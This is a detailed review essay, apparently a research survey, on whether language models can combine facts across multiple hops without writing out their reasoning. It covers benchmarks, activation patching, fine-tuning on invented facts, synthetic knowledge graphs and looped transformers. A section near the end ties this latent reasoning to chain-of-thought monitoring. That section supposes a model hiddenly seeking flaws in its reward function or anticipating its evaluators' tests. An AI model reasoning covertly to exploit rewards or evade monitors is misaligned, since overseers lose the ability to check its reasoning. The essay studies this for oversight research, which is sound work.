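| Model | Layers | Bridge readable, successes | Bridge readable, failures | Failures repaired, patching the end of the first-hop phrase | Failures repaired, patching the final token |
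|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repair rates are striking, but the criterion is lenient. A failure counts as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gives the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 of them, so some repairs may be luck. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work. The timing evidence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The bridge appeared later in failures than in successes for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

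Late retrieval of the bridge can't fully explain the failures, because the bridge is present in many of them. For LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes found it at the end of the first-hop phrase in 46% of successes and 46% of failures. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes, in its summary of this literature, that higher layers often don't use a bridge that the model has correctly retrieved. Still, back-patching suggests why a looped transformer might do better at this kind of task.

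The hop-by-hop order also seems not to hold in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. They found the expected order with two hops, but with four hops in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). If the model had to find the bridge before computing the answer, the answer should not appear first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers loosely recall many things related to the question, including the answer, and that later layers select from them. They compare the early signal to intuition, and found that disrupting it did more damage in the weaker of their two models.

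That early signal looks a lot like a shortcut, which is possible when questions haven't been filtered for co-occurrence. Liu and colleagues' results on MQuAKE also suggest shortcuts. When Llama 3 8B could answer each hop separately, it answered 59% of two-hop questions correctly, and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. These scores are far above GPT-4o's on SOCRATES, although Llama 3 8B is a small model. The questions differ in other ways too, but if each extra hop required another reasoning step, accuracy should be lower at four hops than at three.

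### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The clearest single case of a hidden bridge comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". To trace the steps, they built a more readable approximation of the model's feed-forward layers from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or capitals. They traced influence from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin.

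They then intervened in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. In a more telling experiment, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the second hop must have used the state represented in the activations.

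Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The more careful technical paper, by Lindsey and colleagues, reports that the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that hidden two-hop reasoning happens in a production model, but not how often.

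SOCRATES would exclude this question because Dallas and Austin appear together in many documents. I think the main weakness of using co-occurrence to define clean reasoning is that a model can have a shortcut available without relying on it alone. Researchers can use a filtered dataset to estimate how often models succeed when a shortcut is unlikely, and use tracing to see what a model did on one question where a shortcut was available.

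### What a new score would mean

The 4.8 billion documents stand in for training data that most developers don't disclose. A private corpus or a text in another language could still link a subject and an answer that never appear together in them. The filter can also remove questions unnecessarily, because two names can appear in the same long list without being connected. Neither error matters much for the score of 6%, which hidden shortcuts could only have raised, but they matter more for the 80% on countries.

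The dataset's age is a bigger problem. SOCRATES is public, and an item published with its answer puts the subject and the answer in the same document. Training on a copy of the dataset therefore restores the link that Yang and colleagues worked to exclude. Ward, Gould and Woodruff did not publicly release the datasets they used in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for this reason. A high SOCRATES score from a 2026 model would need a new contamination check before it could count as evidence of reasoning. Even then, the dataset stops at two hops, so it can't show at what greater depth the model would fail.

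Newer results therefore come from other questions. Greenblatt found hidden reasoning over two and three hops in recent frontier models. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off. Its chains use 30 Wikidata relations and run from one to six hops, with 200 chains of each length. For questions from memory, a chain counted only if the model knew every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

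Those two-hop scores are far above 7.6%, but they don't show that models have improved by that much. Detkov and colleagues excluded chains where non-consecutive entities have a direct link in Wikidata, which is a much weaker filter than searching billions of documents. One of their examples asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and many pages about the film must mention that Steven Spielberg was born in 1946. The mix of relations also differs, and given how much results differed between countries and years in SOCRATES, that alone could account for a large difference.

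Their comparison between memory and context is more useful. When they stated the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. So the models can link two facts without writing out the steps, but they have difficulty when both facts must come from the weights. This fits Biran and colleagues' account fairly well, because attention can fetch a fact in the prompt at almost any layer, whereas a fact in the weights may be available only in layers the model has already passed.

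With real facts, though, nobody can be sure how a model reached a correct answer. Balesni and colleagues tried Biran's questions and concluded that they couldn't confidently credit the correct answers to two-hop reasoning, so they taught their models fictional facts instead.

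## Fictional facts taught by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Balesni and colleagues used it to teach models about fictional people, so that no document from the original training could link a question to its answer. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, they called the failure they found the "two-hop curse", a name other researchers still use. The revised version, from September 2025, has a more cautious title and reports successes as well as failures.

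### Russ, Hay and Showing

The experiment uses 693 invented triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3. Every triplet yields four kinds of question:

| Question | Correct reply | 450 demonstrated triplets | 243 held-out triplets |
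|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ married to? | Russ is married to Hay. | Training | Training |
| In which city was Hay born? | Hay was born in Showing. | Training | Training |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (step by step) | The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. | Training | Test |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (directly) | Showing | Training | Test |

The demonstrated triplets are meant to teach the model to combine two facts, and the held-out triplets test whether it has learned to do so. Each question comes in 30 paraphrases so that the model learns the fact and not just one wording of it. That makes 68,580 training examples.

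Suppose Russ's triplet is held out. The model reads in one example that Russ is married to Hay and in another that Hay was born in Showing, but it never sees Russ and Showing together, so it can't recall the answer to the two-hop question. Nothing in the wording favours Showing over any other city. Balesni and colleagues allowed the open models to output only tokens from the list of possible answers, to stop them from writing down the intermediate step. They also rejected any reply that named the bridge.

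After fine-tuning on fictional facts, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all recalled the individual facts and did well on held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy alone could miss partial success, since a model might raise the probability of "Showing" from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 and still name another city. The loss would show this improvement because it falls as the probability of the correct answer rises. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss after shuffling those answers among the questions. The two were nearly identical throughout training, so the models gave the correct answers no noticeable preference over the shuffled ones. Removing the step-by-step examples, or all the two-hop examples, from the training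 data did not change this result.

### Two attempts at a repair

One possible cause is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order across its layers, but this alone should leave accuracy near 50%, not near zero.

Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea directly on Llama 3 8B. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and then all the layers on the two-hop examples. They ran this sequence twice because each stage can erase some of what the model learned before. The test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at reasoning in writing, so the comparison is imperfect, but storing facts in the wrong order across layers clearly isn't the only obstacle.

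The other attempt rewarded the model for representing the bridge. Ordinary training only scores the words that the model outputs, whether it memorised them or worked them out. Balesni and colleagues added a second term:

total loss = language-modelling loss + c × bridge loss

The researchers calculated the bridge loss from the activation at layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge. For "Russ's spouse", that activation should encode Hay. In the logit lens version, the loss was low if passing the activation straight to the output stage would make the model output "Hay". In the embed lens version, it was low if the activation resembled the vector that represents "Hay" at the model's input.

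Neither version improved direct answers, but the training also failed to produce the intended representation on held-out questions. The bridge loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the held-out ones, where the activation's similarity to the bridge's input numbers was about 0.2 (1 would be a perfect match). The models had apparently memorised the bridges for the demonstrated triplets without learning to find new ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that did represent Hay would answer "Showing".

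Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents the bridge differently as an output than as an input. Training on the fact that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, while training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to use Hay as an input. The internal pattern that leads the model to say "Hay" may not be one it can use to look up a fact about Hay. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the name then enters the model as an ordinary input.

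### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the held-out questions correctly without writing out the steps when both facts about a couple always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first. It did about as well when sentences about the couple's heights and their climbing separated the two facts. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples came in between, and it was back at chance with ten other couples, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

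Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but their explanation describes something closer to a shortcut. Since "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same document, training can link the two directly. A model that had only learned which names and cities occur together would beat chance without using Hay. The document includes three other couples, so the fair baseline would be a random choice among its four cities, but they don't report that baseline.

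Their other test is more convincing. They gave Llama 3 8B the facts about 11 couples in the prompt, in random order and without fine-tuning, and it again answered some of the two-hop questions. The model could not have memorised a link between Russ and Showing in training.

Even this ability takes a lot of training to develop. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, with seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say who was born in the same year as whom, and the last asks for one of the linked people's birth years. The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. Llama 3 8B is about the same size as the largest models tested but had far more training.

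Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, examined the effect of shared documents with real text. Developers usually pack several documents into each training sequence to save computation. Prato and colleagues continued training three small Gemma and Llama models on Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and varied the number of articles per sequence. They filled each sequence with articles attached to a single question, so the articles needed for an answer often appeared in the same sequence.

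On HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 3B answered 56.7% of questions correctly after training on one article at a time, 67.5% with six articles packed into each sequence, and 62.6% with ten. A larger batch of separate articles didn't have the same effect. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, most of the benefit disappeared when the model couldn't attend from one article to another. Gemma scored 63.7% when each pass through the data used new pairs of articles, 57.0% when the pairs stayed the same, and 58.6% without packing.

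Prato and colleagues call this latent reasoning because the facts come from memory, but their models write out the articles they recall before answering, which makes it externalized reasoning. Packing several articles into each training sequence also made the recalled text more accurate. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama 3.2 3B recalled the wrong content for 21.8% of the articles it named correctly, and this fell to 4.6% with six articles per sequence. The higher scores may therefore reflect better recall rather than better combination. The layout of the training text affects what a model can later do with the facts, which matters for experiments like Balesni's. Teaching every invented fact in its own example rules out a direct link between facts, but it is also an unfavourable way for a model to learn.

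### One invented fact and one real one

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first of the two facts needed to answer each question. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they could ask it who created Nadia's favourite language. They built 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real facts. Without written reasoning, it got roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled answers.

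They call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. A later rerun makes the effect look smaller. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used 18 of these datasets, with 1,380 two-hop questions, and also measured accuracy before any fine-tuning:

| Condition | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8% | 9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| With Balesni's embed lens | 17% | 11% |
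| With Balesni's logit lens | 22% | 20% |
| With Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
| Real fact only, bridge named in the question | 67% | 66% |

The models couldn't have known about these people before fine-tuning, so the scores of 8% and 9% must come from guessing. The name may sometimes help. One of Balesni's examples gives Nadia's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Ordinary fine-tuning added nine points for Llama but only two for Qwen. Shi trained a small set of added weights, which may partly explain Qwen's weak result. Still, success in the mixed condition evidently depends on the model and the training method.

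Success with invented facts does not prove that a model is reasoning. The model cannot have read the answer, but training can still build a direct link between the two ends of the chain, as Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) show in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They trained a one-layer model on single facts plus trivial examples in which the bridge maps to itself, such as "Hay" to "Hay". The model had no second layer in which to take a second step, but it answered two-hop questions it had never seen because training had associated the subject directly with the final answer.

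Lin and colleagues found signs of the same thing in large models fine-tuned on single facts. They used prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel was born, without mentioning its author. For two-hop questions that a model answered correctly after fine-tuning, the probability of the final answer rose on these incomplete prompts too. Similarly, a model that learns that Nadia likes Scala might associate her name with everything connected with Scala, including Odersky. A simple check would be to ask about Nadia without mentioning her favourite language. If the model still named Odersky, the two-hop question would need only one hop after fine-tuning.

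### Why newly taught facts are hard to use

Shi offers an explanation close to Balesni's, with more direct evidence. He gave three models false facts about real subjects, for example that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, a fine-tuned model replied "Latvia". It had learned to produce the bridge but didn't use it to find the language. Each model answered 30% of 213 such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. The models had scored between 51% and 54% on the same chains with the original facts.

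Shi then recorded the original model's activation as it read the new bridge in a neutral sentence ("This is about Latvia") and inserted that activation into the fine-tuned model at the phrase describing the bridge. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy to about 54%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method. The fine-tuned model could still take the second hop if it was given the bridge in a usable form.

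His training method builds in that form from the start. It adds a penalty for the distance between the two activations:

reading loss = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here h is the activation at the end of a phrase such as "Yulia Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship", and e is the original model's activation at the same layer when given "Latvia". Another term keeps the model's representations of other people's citizenship from changing. The training includes no two-hop questions. On Balesni's mixed datasets, this method raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49%.

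This is good evidence that the poor results in the mixed condition come from how fine-tuning stores a fact rather than from an inability to take two steps. But Shi's method doesn't solve the case of Russ and Hay, because it copies the model's existing reading of the bridge, and the model has no information about Hay before fine-tuning. One could teach it Hay's birthplace first and then copy the reading, but Shi's experiments always use a real bridge.

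Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested chains in which both facts were new to the model. They took the facts from biomedical and academic databases, after checking that the original models could answer at most about 6% of such questions. One chain links embryos to IGFBP3, a gene expressed in them, and IGFBP3 to mecasermin, a drug that targets it. Six Qwen and Llama models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered between 5% and 18% of the chained questions.

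Those scores are above zero, but some of the correct answers may come from a shortcut. In at least some of the experiments, each fact had its own training run. A model that has just learned one new drug name might answer any drug question with that name, without using the gene. The gap between recall and use also tended to widen when a run taught more facts, as one would expect if models sometimes succeeded because they had few new answers to choose from.

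Dai and colleagues then copied the activations for the chain's starting point from one layer to another within the same model, which raised accuracy to between 18% and 54%. As with Biran's back-patching, they could choose the most effective layers only by checking the answers, so these figures are upper limits. Still, they suggest that the models often held the necessary information at a layer where the next step couldn't use it. A training method based on this idea nearly doubled Qwen's accuracy on chained questions. In Shi's tests, where the model had already learned the second fact, the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

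None of this fully explains why a real second fact should help. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because models learn to repeat words, but a pretrained model can presumably repeat "Hay" as well. Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest a better possible explanation. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a fact works as the second hop only if it has already appeared in that role during training. Ordinary text may use real facts this way, as it may for the countries in SOCRATES, whereas no training example for a held-out triplet uses Hay's birthplace as a second hop. If this explanation is right, models should fail when a real fact is followed by an invented one. Balesni's mixed datasets all put the invented fact first, so they can't test this prediction.

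The mismatch between the bridge's output and input forms may also be hard to remove by training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built looped transformers that pass the bridge to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of the three versions answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when the training loss covered only the answers. When the loss covered every token, as it normally does in language-model training, accuracy rose and then declined.

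### Clean tests and oversight

Invented facts are the strictest control against recall, but they can produce spurious failures because fine-tuned facts behave differently from those learned in pretraining. If Balesni and colleagues had stopped after their first two experiments, their results would have seemed to strongly support chain-of-thought monitoring.

This is partly why they doubt that multi-hop trivia is a good stand-in for the reasoning that matters in oversight. A model looking for a flaw in its reward function, or working out how its evaluators will test it, may find the relevant facts in its prompt or store them in a more accessible form than trivia. If so, its failure to connect Russ with Showing would be falsely reassuring. They would rather have an agent attempt a harmful task while a second model monitors its written reasoning.

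A trial with a monitored agent is closer to the real concern, but its result is harder to interpret. The agent may fail because it lacks a skill unrelated to hidden reasoning, or get caught because that particular monitor was good. Neither outcome helps much in predicting how the next model will do. Two-hop questions isolate one ability, are easy to repeat on each new model, and can reveal general facts about learning, such as the difference between stating a fact and using it. It is therefore reasonable to keep them alongside agent trials, provided that nobody treats a failure on newly taught facts as a limit on hidden reasoning in general.

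The fine-tuning design is also poorly suited to measuring how many steps a model can take. Adding a third or fourth invented fact to each chain would be easy, but the test would only produce the same failure if models still can't reliably combine two facts.

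## Invented worlds learned from scratch: the k-hop knowledge graphs

Fine-tuning adds invented facts to a model that already knows many others, and the results depend heavily on how the model stores the new ones. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a small model from random weights on only an invented world. No answer can leak into the training data, because the experimenter writes all of it and knows exactly which facts the model has seen combined.

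Each invented world is a knowledge graph, a set of entities joined by labelled links such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". A k-hop question starts at one entity and follows k links to the answer. The models in these experiments answer with a single token, so they cannot first write down the entities in between, called bridge entities.

### Two-hop composition after very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 links drawn from 200 relations, for a total of 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on all the facts and on a sample of two-hop questions with their answers. They left 5% of the facts out of these questions, so the model learned those facts individually but never practiced combining them.

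With 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact, the model fitted over 99% of its training data within about 14,000 steps. Until then, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on the new questions came close to 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. On questions that joined two unpractised facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

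Wang and colleagues read and swapped activations at different points in training to find out how the model's method changed. The model probably began by memorising each two-hop question with its answer. Later, the layers up to the fifth retrieved the bridge, and the layers above used it to retrieve the answer. This second method stores less, because it keeps each fact at most twice and none of the two-hop answers. Training also penalised large weights, which favours efficient solutions, and a stronger penalty made grokking happen sooner.

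More questions per fact make memorising harder. The speed of grokking depended on this ratio and hardly at all on the amount of data. At 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training questions. This is less impressive than it sounds because a practised fact in this world leads on to only about 19 other practised facts, so the model had already seen around 95% of all possible questions.

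The two-stage method also explains the failure on unpractised facts. The second hop takes place in the upper layers, and storing a fact there helps during training only if some question uses it as a second hop. A comparison task supports this explanation. The model could say which of two people was younger even with unpractised facts, because neither lookup depends on the other and it could find both ages at the same time in the lower layers.

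Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the first and second hops separately. After long training, their model could use an unpractised fact as the first hop, but never as the second. It failed when no training question had used the fact as a second hop, even if some had used it as a first hop.

Changing the data alone can close the gap. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also used an ordinary GPT-2-style model, but presented each individual fact a second time in a format that matched its role as a second hop. The paper reports that accuracy on unpractised facts stayed near zero without the extra format, but rose with it, after a long delay, until the model generalized completely.

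### How much data each hop costs

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generator for questions of two, three and four hops, because two-hop questions alone can't show how difficulty grows with the number of hops. Its larger world has 500 people in five tiers of 100. Each of 20 relations, such as instructor or teacher, links everyone below the top tier to one person in the next tier up. All questions start in the bottom tier, so a chain of up to four hops always has exactly one answer and never doubles back.

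The facts about each person form a short paragraph, and a question reads "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Since there are 100 starting people and 20 choices of relation at each hop, the number of possible questions is:

possible questions = 100 × 20^k

Yao and colleagues trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 12 layers, from random weights. The training data contained all the facts and a random sample of questions of one length. They counted the task as learned if accuracy on unseen questions exceeded 80%.

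| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest training set that worked | Share of all questions | Accuracy | Next smaller set tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | one half | 99.9% | none |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | one quarter | 94.6% | 100,000 (4.9%) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | one eighth | 100% | 1,000,000 (6.3%) |

The model learned to answer four-hop questions from an eighth of all the possible ones, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. But each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions it needed by about ten. A larger model didn't help much. On a smaller world with 10 relations, GPT-2 medium and large needed as much data as GPT-2 small. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 weights didn't reduce the data needed on the larger world either.

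The exact factor of ten is uncertain because the sizes tried were far apart. The threshold for four hops could lie between one and two million questions, and nobody tested fewer than 20,000 for two hops. Training also stopped after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for the four-hop task on the larger world, whereas Wang's model needed around 700,000 steps to generalize. Some of the training sets that failed might have worked with much longer training, in which case the table shows how much data a model needs to learn the task quickly.

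A longer chain involves more facts, but it also allows many more sequences of relations. To find out which matters, Yao and colleagues restricted the first two hops of the four-hop questions to a single relation each. The model then learned the task from 20,000 questions, and the number it needed rose rapidly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that longer chains require more training data mainly because there are more combinations of relations. The results from the smaller world fit this explanation, because with 10 relations instead of 20, each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by only four or five.

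But the restriction may also have shortened the chain. If the first two relations never change, each of the 100 starting people always leads to the same person two tiers up, and the model can memorise that link as one fact. A nominal four-hop question would then have a serial depth of three. The experiment changes the number of combinations and probably the depth, so it can't fully separate their effects.

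### Starting with easier questions

Curriculum learning, which presents questions in order of difficulty, greatly reduces the data needed. Yao and colleagues trained the model on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop questions, then four-hop questions. The model reached 100% on four hops with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. For three hops, 40,000 questions were enough instead of 200,000.

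These budgets leave out the easier questions. The four-hop curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000, so the saving is nearly ninefold rather than twentyfold. For three hops, the saving is a little under threefold.

The order mattered, because the same easier questions helped much less when the model saw all the questions mixed together from the start. On four hops, it still needed two million. Measurements during training suggest a reason. With a curriculum, the model first developed layers that found the first bridge, then built the later hops on top of them. Without one, it had to develop the whole chain at once, and nothing useful appeared until about step 17,000.

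### Watching the lookups happen

Yao and colleagues used two methods to see how the four-hop model found its answers. One was probing, in which they trained a simple classifier to identify an entity in the chain from the activations at a single layer and token. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. Only the last token before the answer held information about all four entities in the chain, including the answer.

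As with Patchscopes, a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Ye and colleagues could read the correct bridge from their two-hop model's activations 92.1% of the time early in training, when the model could answer hardly any new questions. The model's reasoning improved along with the similarity of its representations of the same bridge across different questions.

Activation patching tests use more directly. The experimenter runs two questions whose chains differ at only one hop, copies the activation at one layer from the second run into the first, and measures the damage:

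causal effect = probability of the right answer before the swap − probability after it

Changing the first entity in the chain had the largest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered in still higher layers. The model evidently followed the chain upwards through its layers, roughly as its designers intended. Nobody can match every layer to a hop this neatly in a pretrained model, partly because nobody knows which facts were combined in its training data.

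### What the depth theorem proves

If each hop takes its own layer or two, longer chains need deeper models. Yao and colleagues prove a version of this:

L ≥ k ÷ (8 × p × d × H)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits used to store each number, d the number of values in each activation, and H the number of attention heads, the units that fetch information from earlier tokens.

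The proof puts an upper bound on how much information can reach the end of the question. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the model processes the relations before it reaches the name. Only the last four tokens, starting with the name, can connect the relations to Jennifer. Each head in each layer can deliver at most p × d bits to each of those tokens, so together they receive at most 4 × L × p × d × H bits. That total must be enough to distinguish every mapping from starting person to answer that a chain of relations can produce.

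The number of different mappings depends on the relations. If every relation linked people to themselves, all chains would produce the same mapping and one layer would be enough. The proof therefore constructs a hard case from two relations, one that moves everybody along a circle and one that sends one particular person to a dead end. Chains of k such relations produce at least 1.5^k different mappings, and distinguishing them takes more than k ÷ 2 bits. Rearranging this bound gives the formula.

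This argument works only if the heads' attention patterns don't depend on the starting person. Otherwise the last tokens could fetch different information for Jennifer than for Robert, and the count would no longer hold. Yao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way that varying the patterns would help, but they leave open whether the theorem is true without the assumption.

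More importantly, the lower bound on depth is tiny. For the GPT-2 model in these experiments, with 768 values per activation, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the divisor is about 1.18 million. The theorem therefore does not rule out a single layer handling a chain of a million hops. It proves that the required depth must eventually grow in proportion to the chain when everything else stays fixed, but it gives no useful bound for four hops.

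A small experiment on the world with 10 relations is more informative. It used the amount of data that had been sufficient for the 12-layer model:

| Question type | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To score above 90%, the model needed one more layer than the number of hops. But the partial scores don't fit a strict rule of one hop per layer. A two-layer model got 25% of the four-hop questions right, when guessing would give 2%, so it must have answered some of them another way.

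*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes how width can replace depth. In its theoretical constructions, a model that answers k-hop questions without written steps needs either a feed-forward layer about as wide as the number of facts, or embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) whose size grows with the number of relations to the power k. If the model can write its steps, one layer is enough for any number of hops, and each hop requires only a small increase in embedding size. The number of layers alone therefore doesn't set a firm limit on hidden hops, although replacing depth with width can require a very large model.

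### Using the same layers again

A looped transformer should avoid the storage problem that made Wang's model fail, because the second pass uses the same layers, and so the same stored facts, as the first. Wang and colleagues tried a simple form of looping by giving their model's first four and last four layers the same weights. The model then generalized to unpractised facts, though much more slowly than to practised ones.

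*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies looping in more detail. It distinguishes three kinds of generalization: to new questions about practised facts (in-distribution), to questions about unpractised facts (systematic), and to chains longer than any in training (depth extrapolation).

The systematic test used a two-hop world of the same size as Wang's and a block of four layers. With one pass through the block, the model never correctly answered questions about unpractised facts. With two passes it did, and with four it learned to do so sooner, even when measured in hours of computing. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes, never answered them correctly either.

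For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities and 10 relations, and added one hop to the curriculum whenever the model reached 95% on the longest questions so far. A model trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, one trained with eight passes learned up to 16, and one trained with a number of passes that varied between two and eight learned more than 20. When they ran more passes at test time than in training, the six-pass model could handle 17 hops and the eight-pass model 24.

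Longer chains required much less additional training than in Yao's experiments. One model needed over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but then reached 19 hops with little further training. The training data had only 15,000 questions of each length, although there are two trillion possible ten-hop questions. This is as expected if the model had learned a general step that it could repeat. The tenfold increase in training per hop in Yao's experiments is therefore not inherent to multi-hop questions. Under the same curriculum, ordinary models of up to 24 layers did worse than looped models of equal depth and never handled chains longer than those they had trained on.

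After a certain number of extra passes, the right answer's margin over its closest competitor starts to shrink, a problem called overthinking. For the model trained with a varying number of passes, using more than 15 did not further improve results on longer chains. The results also depend on a particular weight initialization. With the usual initialization, five runs of the same model behaved quite differently, and one could not handle longer chains at all.

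### A false success at 80 hops

An early version of this experiment seemed to go much further. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues then patched activations in a 60-hop question and found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer.

This was possible because, in the original world, two people could have the same instructor. Chains from different starting points could therefore merge, leaving fewer possible endings as the chains got longer. The last few relations could nearly determine the answer by themselves. In the corrected world, no two entities share a target under the same relation, so different starting points always lead to different endings and every relation matters. All the results up to 24 hops come from this version.

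Yao's generator links people at random, so it has a mild form of the same flaw. If the links are independent, a given sequence of four relations can lead to only about 32 of the 100 people in the top tier. A model that ignored the starting person could score somewhat above 1%, but nowhere near 100%. The flaw makes little difference at four hops but would seriously distort a 40-hop version.

Even high accuracy on unpractised facts doesn't guarantee that a model is reasoning as intended. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with shared layers on extra questions that used the unpractised facts only as second hops. Its accuracy rose late and steeply, as in grokking, but the correct bridge didn't appear in the middle layers. When the model later learned new facts, it could recall them but couldn't combine them with old ones.

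### Why plain looping falls short

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave looped models a harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They built two worlds that use the same 50 relations but have no entities in common. Each world has 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The model learned all the facts in both worlds, but saw two-hop questions about only the first. With two passes, it correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first world but only 8.3% of questions about the second.

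Kohli's looped models did much better on unpractised facts than Fu's models, probably because Kohli's test was easier. The unpractised facts in Kohli's test made up a twentieth of a single world, and their entities had served as bridges in other questions. Kohli's training data also had 7.2 two-hop questions per practised fact, compared with two in Fu's.

After the first pass, Fu's model had computed the bridge entity. Decoding its activation as an output gave the correct entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both worlds. But the activation was not very similar to the embedding that represents the entity's name in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second. The second pass therefore received the bridge in a form it had not been trained to use.

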